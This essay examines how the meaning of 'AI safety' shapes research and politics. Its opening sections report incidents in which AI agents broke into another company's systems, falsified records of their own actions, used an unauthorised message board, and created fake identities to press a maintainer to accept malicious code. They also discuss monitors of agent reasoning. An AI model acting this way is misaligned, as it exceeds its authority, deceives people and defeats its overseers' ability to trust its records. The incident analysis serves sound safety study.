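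But OpenAI's account also suggests that filters are relevant to autonomy risk. The company had not given these agents the protections that its customers' agents have, such as safety classifiers and automatic review of actions. It later found that ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this evaluation by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI's monitors that read an agent's written reasoning weren't running either. The company says they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

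Such a monitor is similar to a content filter, except that its policy is about whether an AI system exceeds its authority. So people who work on loss of control use content moderators' tools, though they look for different things.

OpenAI's estimate is probably somewhat optimistic. The company made it afterwards, knowing what to look for, and METR didn't check it. The agents had also been looking for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR examined contained some falsification, all of it on a small scale. Falsified records make any monitor that relies on them less reliable. A monitor's warnings also help only if somebody acts on them. An OpenAI team had noticed agents using an unauthorised message board in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant it was.

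### The British test runs

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a smaller incident in which agents mostly tried to do harm through words. The institute tested seven models in 122 runs of a hacking challenge on a simulated network. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

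In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created several fake online identities to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

A moderator would call this fraud, and a trust and safety team has rules against fake accounts. But a filter for abusive language has no basis for flagging a polite message from someone who doesn't exist. To catch it, a filter would need information showing that the sender was an AI agent and that nobody had asked it to contact anyone.

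These runs don't show how well the companies' own filters against hacking would have worked, because the institute had switched them off to measure what the models could do. It had also left internet access open. It hadn't told the agents not to deceive people, because this hadn't seemed necessary with models trained for alignment. So the incident is better evidence about the limits of alignment training. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it had to go beyond the task to solve it, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed.

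Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort under unusual conditions, so the rate of nine runs out of 43 may be less worrying than it sounds. AISI also isn't sure whether that agent thought the people it was deceiving were real.

### Whether safety scores measure safety

When an AI company reports that a new model does better on safety tests, the improvement may only mean that the model is more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated how often this happens. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, the charity that published the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

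The researchers collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, so they treated it as a single measure of capability. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. The correlation could range from −100 per cent, for reversed rankings, to 100 per cent, for identical ones, and they counted anything below 40 per cent as low.

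| What a high score means | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knows everyday moral rules | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Gives answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Shows little social bias | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Resists jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Doesn't just agree with the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
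| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

About half of the safety tests were closely tied to capability, so a company could use them for safetywashing.

The results don't clearly favour either side. More capable models didn't automatically do better on resistance to jailbreaks or on most measures of bias, which are the areas closest to content moderation. But scores on some tests from research on superhuman AI rose with capability. For example, researchers use GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, to study how people could supervise an AI that knows more than they do, but models' scores on it had a 77.7 per cent correlation with capability. By this standard, someone who tunes a jailbreak filter has a better claim to be doing distinct safety work than someone who raises a model's GPQA score.

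A safety gain that comes from general capability can still be real. If a chatbot gives fewer wrong doses because it knows more medicine, its users are safer. The study is more useful for deciding what safety researchers should work on, since companies will improve capability anyway. As Ren and colleagues acknowledge, a low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good. The figure for weapons was almost inevitable, because that test measures scientific knowledge and counts it against the model.

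Later work partly confirms these findings. Wang and colleagues found that models with more general knowledge were much better at recognising unsafe behaviour in a transcript (a correlation of 0.71 with one knowledge test) but hardly any better at resisting jailbreaks (0.08). *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures whether agents are inclined to do dangerous things, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which tested ten recent models, found almost no correlation between a model's language ability and the success rate of attacks (−0.03) after removing the average differences between models and between languages. Before that adjustment, the correlation was −0.47, with attacks succeeding less often where language ability was greater.

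These studies fairly consistently support separating what a model knows about safety from how it behaves. None of them repeats the whole 2024 survey, so we can't assume that half of today's safety tests have the same fault. Correlations across a few models can also be due to chance. Wang and colleagues found what looked like a trade-off between two safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models.

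They also found a test that rewards a program for not thinking at all. The program has to say whether each transcript is safe or unsafe, and 52.7 per cent of them are unsafe. If it always answers "unsafe", it catches every unsafe one, so its recall is 1, and it is right 52.7 per cent of the time, so its precision is 0.527. The test combines the two into a score called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / 1.527 ≈ 0.69

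Five of the 21 real models scored lower than this. A test that gives full marks to a chatbot that refuses everything has the same fault.

### Whether public filters are theatre

Yitz, the forum writer who complained about "safety theater" in September 2022, also had reasons unrelated to the reputation of people who worry about extinction. Yitz argued that a company wouldn't release a model it really thought was dangerous, that a filter mainly protects the company from blame, and that someone else will soon publish a similar model without one. Yitz also argued that a model that produces harmful output is still misaligned if a filter hides that output from users, and that serious faults may then go unnoticed for longer.

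One reader doubted that anyone who saw a filtered image generator concluded it was safe. The reader also pointed out that people had already manipulated a chatbot into making violent threats, so a public product needs some filtering.

The argument about release was stronger in 2022, when the examples were image generators and rude chatbots. A model can be useful to millions of biology students and dangerous in the hands of a few people. A filter that stops 95 per cent of jailbreaks while refusing few additional conversations gives a company a reasonable way to serve the students while making dangerous help harder to get. The objection about copies still holds if anyone can download an equally capable model, since nobody can force them to keep the filter on.

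Yitz's point about misalignment is correct, as the events at OpenAI illustrate. OpenAI had strong safeguards on its public products while agents with fewer safeguards were attacking another company from inside OpenAI's research systems. How carefully ChatGPT answered questions was therefore a poor guide to the risk. ChatGPT's filters can still be useful, but a company that offers such filters as evidence that it can control its agents is giving false reassurance.

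### Which harms filtering reduces

Filters most directly reduce harms from speech, at least when a single message is recognisably harmful. They are less useful when the harm builds up over months of ordinary-looking conversation.

Output filters also reduce misuse when the misuser has to use the company's own service and needs something distinctive, such as a recipe for a nerve agent. They do much less to prevent misuse when the request looks ordinary.

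Filtering does little for reliability. A filter can withhold a wrong answer if it detects the error, but it can't supply the right answer, and it has no effect on a self-driving car that fails to detect a pedestrian. Making a model more capable seems to reduce factual mistakes more than filtering does, but it also gives the model more knowledge that someone could misuse.

Filtering a chatbot's replies does nothing to stop thieves from copying the weights.

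Filtering replies for offensive or forbidden content does almost nothing to reduce autonomy risk. A filter that checks an agent's reasoning and actions, and can interrupt the agent, might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. But it doesn't change what the agent is trying to do, so it has to work every time, including during the company's own tests.

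## What a broad or a narrow meaning does to research and politics

Filtering a chatbot's replies and controlling an agent are different jobs, but people could use one name for both. The name matters in practice if it changes who supports the work, who pays for it, or which harms a company or government has to prevent. People made predictions about this in 2024, and some can now be checked.

### The predictions of March 2024

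The best-known case against a broad meaning is Albergotti (2024), *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, published by the news site Semafor. Albergotti compared AI safety with a version of OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, that had to deal with everything from discrimination to carbon emissions. He thought no agency could attend to all of that, and that the people who guard against bioweapons probably shouldn't also be responsible for the ethnic diversity of an image generator's pictures.

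There is a good argument against giving every job to one team, but a broad field can have specialists, as medicine does. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), for example, is part of the US Department of Labor, which also runs programmes to retrain workers.

Albergotti's other argument was about politics. A committee that advises the White House had just held a panel on what AI safety should include. Someone who attended told him that the broad meaning mixes content moderation, which is inherently political, with subjects that aren't, such as preventing bioweapons. The attendee worried that "AI safety" would come to mean what conservatives call "woke AI". Paul Christiano had warned of a similar backlash in 2022.

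Eliezer Yudkowsky told Albergotti that people who work on bias were probably broadening every term for work on preventing extinction in order to stop that work. He called this a guess and gave no evidence for it.

Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied that AI safety had always been broad and that the British institute was trying to narrow it. She was right that trust and safety teams had long used "safety" broadly, though early academic writing on "AI safety" was mostly about very powerful machines. She also expected the broad meaning to win support, citing young people's mental health, fraud against the elderly and the surveillance of workers, issues that concerned some people in both parties.

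### What happened to the word

The attendee's prediction soon looked accurate. In June 2024 Axios compared "AI safety" to "election integrity", which everyone supports but each speaker defines differently. It reported that Elon Musk was leading an effort to redefine AI safety as removing limits on what AI may say. In 2025 Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes, and the American commerce secretary complained about censorship when he renamed the American one.

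It is harder to tell whether the broad meaning caused any of this, because there were at least three other causes.

Some critics had made the connection before the panel met. Nine months before Albergotti's article, Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized, it's worse than that* (2023) discussed Marc Andreessen's comparison with social media moderation and his call to reject "niche morality".

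The companies' own products also annoyed people. Retraining the models would have taken many months and a lot of money, according to Axios, so companies added patchy limits instead. People on the right took Google's pictures of black founding fathers as proof that AI was "woke". They would surely have disliked the pictures just as much if Google had called its adjustments quality control.

Donald Trump, backed by heavy spending from Musk, then won the November 2024 election. Trump's administration disliked regulation as well as censorship, and it attacked diversity programmes that had never been labelled AI safety, so work on biased algorithms would probably have lost federal support whatever it was called.

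The word "safety" may still have made some difference. An institute that tested whether models would help with weapons was easier to accuse of censorship because companies used the same word for their speech rules. The British case is better evidence, since a Labour government with no campaign against "woke AI" still announced that its institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The government may have wanted to keep the rest of the institute's work out of this dispute, but it may also have wanted to please Washington, so even this evidence is ambiguous.

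Albergotti had also predicted that lumping the subjects together would reduce their chances of success. In both countries, the tests for weapons and hacking continued after the change of name, but the British institute dropped testing for bias. If the broad meaning did any damage, it was mostly to work on bias, the less popular subject.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Many researchers who work on bias fear the opposite, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

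Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about its present harms, others read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that only the topic would differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was and how large its impact would be.

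The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines changed people's ratings of present harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of present harms | First measurement | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
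| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If talk of extinction distracted people, these numbers should be negative, but only one is, and that fall didn't recur in the third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few results will appear significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the rise of 0.18 was the only clear change of the six, although the fall of 0.42 narrowly missed the usual cutoff for statistical significance. Participants also continued to think present harms were more likely than a catastrophe.

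This is fairly strong evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about bias, at least in the short term. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, cites the experiments and makes the general claim in its title. But people can rate themselves as worried about every risk at once, while a funder can't spend the same million dollars on two projects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating chatbots as human, likewise concludes that the experiments don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

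Present harms may also attract more supporters. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Someone who wants public pressure on AI companies might therefore start with jobs. But that pressure might produce laws about jobs and do nothing about superintelligence.

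### How researchers work together

If a shared name brought researchers together, safety researchers and ethics researchers should often write papers together. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured how often they do in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and searched them for 114 terms from safety research, such as "reward hacking", and 102 from ethics research. A language model then removed irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. Roytburg and Miller drew a network of the people who had written at least two of these papers, connecting any two who had written a paper together.

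In 83.1 per cent of these partnerships, both authors belonged to the same group. Random pairing would produce about half, because the two groups are similar in size. The share was 73.5 per cent for partnerships that involved a safety researcher and 68.2 per cent for those that involved an ethics researcher. Both are lower than the overall figure because a partnership between the groups counts only once in the total but is included in both groups' shares.

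Roytburg and Miller also looked at longer chains of co-authorship, in which one person has written with a second, who has written with a third, and so on. Chains of up to five links connected 16.9 per cent of possible pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When they shuffled the two labels among the researchers, the figure was 21.5 per cent. So the two groups are further apart than they would be by chance, but not enormously.

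The claim that the connection is fragile is weaker. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors are on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between the groups, but the figure was still 52.9 per cent when the labels were shuffled. Most research fields probably depend on a few people who write papers with many others.

About half of the authors in the network had used terms from both lists, so many researchers at least mention the other group's subjects, though one passing use of a term was enough to count. Researchers can also read each other's work without writing papers together.

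The study can't show that separate names keep the groups apart. A mathematician who studies deceptive models and a sociologist who studies hiring might never collaborate even if both called their work AI safety.

### Which harms a narrow meaning leaves out

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to sort the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Its definition of safety was deliberately narrow, covering misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. Safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers. The share of ethics papers stayed between 5 and 7 per cent, so safety grew at these conferences without replacing ethics.

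Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. The low counts are partly a result of the definition, which put most research on social bias under ethics. Silva therefore also checked the 254 papers that focused on race, whichever group they were in, and found only three that described racial harm in terms of safety.

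Some of the others were about side effects of safety measures. Researchers found that toxic-language filters and some alignment training harm speakers of African American English, and they published this as ethics research. In most kinds of engineering, the people who design a safety measure are expected to study its side effects, but a narrow meaning of "AI safety" makes problems like this easy to miss.

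Few of the papers counted under the narrow definition were about catastrophe either. Just 28 were mainly about control of AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Most of the others dealt with interpretability, attacks on models or alignment training, and that work may also help prevent a catastrophe. Silva's count, like Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's, leaves out the web forums where people discuss extinction.

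Silva's most important evidence comes from the frameworks that the leading AI companies publish to specify which dangers require them to add safeguards. The frameworks mostly cover weapons, hacking and loss of control, and Silva names only two, from NVIDIA and Cohere, that cover discrimination. Thousands of papers on discrimination may therefore have less effect on a model's release than one bad result on a test about pathogens.

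Silva concludes that whether a harm is treated as a catastrophe or a mere bias depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. The paper counts can't establish that, because a company that wrote its framework to prevent mass deaths would leave out biased hiring no matter who the victims were. But the counts do show that anyone who wants companies to act on discrimination has a practical reason to want it included in "safety".

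### What the public thinks

No published poll seems to ask Americans what "AI safety" means. Pollsters use the phrase and let people interpret it for themselves.

In polls, majorities of both Democrats and Republicans support rules for "AI safety". Gallup found that 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans wanted to keep rules for "AI safety and data security", even if that slowed AI development. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that, among 1,007 likely voters, majorities in both parties supported mandatory "AI safety standards", though the institute has an interest in that result. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* describes an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adults whose results didn't depend on the phrase "AI safety". About two thirds thought the government had done too little to control AI, with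 almost no difference between the parties.

Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* reports a March 2025 poll that used a broader wording. In it, 62 per cent of voters favoured strict rules to make AI "safe and fair", even at the expense of innovation, and 20 per cent preferred fewer rules. Most Republicans supported regulation, so the mention of fairness didn't drive them away, but "fair" is a pleasant word that people can interpret as they like. A pollster could learn more by asking half the sample about "safe" AI and the other half about AI that is "safe and free from racial bias".

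These results suggest that the dispute over the word was mainly among politicians, executives and commentators. Most voters may never have heard the claim that AI safety is woke.

### The coalitions of autumn 2026

In September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed several break-ins by their agents, a researcher named Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), a guide that Katie McQue wrote for NPR, describes the factions in the argument that followed:

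- Accelerationists and the "tech right", such as Andreessen and David Sacks, want faster development and few rules. The tech right also wants America to stay ahead of China.
- The populist right, including Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, worries about jobs, children, religion and the power of technology companies.
- "Safetyists", such as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, warn of catastrophe. Effective altruists share the worry, and the guide distinguishes them mainly by their role as funders.
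- The AI ethics camp, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, wants attention for present harms such as bias, surveillance and the exploitation of workers.
- People who see AI as a "normal technology" reject both utopian and apocalyptic predictions.

Some members of these factions made unusual alliances. Bannon appeared at a conference in Washington with Bernie Sanders, a socialist senator, and both called for significant restrictions on AI. Sanders wanted an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China. Bannon wanted slower development, a national regulator and no Chinese access to American AI. They could agree that AI was dangerous without sharing a definition of safety, but their different demands would have made it hard to write a law together.

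The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* likewise found that the dispute didn't follow familiar lines. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted to slow down, while Trump refused. Musk, who had campaigned against limits on what AI may say, wrote that "Dario is right", so he evidently saw speech rules and the control of powerful AI as separate issues.

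Catastrophic risk had regained much of its standing by then. The White House accord was mostly about such risks. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which about eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Neither poll repeated a question from before the summer, so they can't show how much the incidents changed people's minds.

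People still disagreed about the remedies. About three quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans said in the October poll that AI was developing too fast. Respondents to the Politico poll were divided over whether to slow down if America might fall behind. The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* reports that Andreessen's side spoke of a well-financed doomsday "cult", and that Anthropic was raising money to match the spending of Andreessen's political committees. The Defense Department demanded "Americanism, not effective altruism" in a post.

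This counts against the panel attendee's division between political and non-political subjects. Hardly anyone defends bioweapons, but a proposal to slow the whole industry is political even if nobody mentions bias or slurs. Even with a narrow meaning, AI safety would have become political once preventing a catastrophe threatened to cost companies money.

Speech rules also stayed divisive. The accord left them out, and the order against "woke AI" showed how differently the two parties see bias. Protecting children is an exception, as Nelson expected. The populist right worries about children's safety, and many Democrats have supported laws on companion chatbots.

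### Naming each harm separately

Yudkowsky proposes using different names for different problems. He told Albergotti that keeping AI from killing everyone and getting banks' AI to make fair loans are different projects. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has long worked on existential risk, gave similar advice: people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes. He guessed that "AI safety" was near its widest use and that people would soon turn to other adjectives. Governments did turn to other terms, but "security" and "Super Intelligence" are hardly more precise.

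Legislators can already do without the umbrella term "AI safety". California, for example, has one law on catastrophic risk and another on companion chatbots. A politician can support one and oppose the other without taking a position on what "AI safety" means.

A law that lists specific harms can cover only those lawmakers have thought of. Few people in 2025 would have listed AI agents that break into a company to find out how a test is scored. The European code of practice names four risks but also requires companies to look for others, and a general duty like that needs a general description of what to look for. Without one, a new harm may go unregulated until somebody has suffered it, as happened with private conversations between chatbots and teenagers.

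Research that addresses several harms is difficult to fund when each harm has its own budget. For example, one fund might pay for work on hacking and another for work on self-harm. Both might be interested in the experiments on emergent misalignment, in which chatbots trained on insecure code became hostile, but each might expect the other to pay. Research on unpopular topics, such as bias, may also lose funding once it has to compete under its own name.

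The same few people often have the skills to test for several harms. They need access to unreleased models, a lot of computing power and experience in getting round safeguards. A separate institute for each harm would have to negotiate and pay for these again. It makes more sense to have one institute that publishes a list of the harms it tests for, whatever it is called.

More precise names don't prevent political disputes either. "Misinformation" and "bias" each describe a narrower problem than "AI safety", but people argue more about both.
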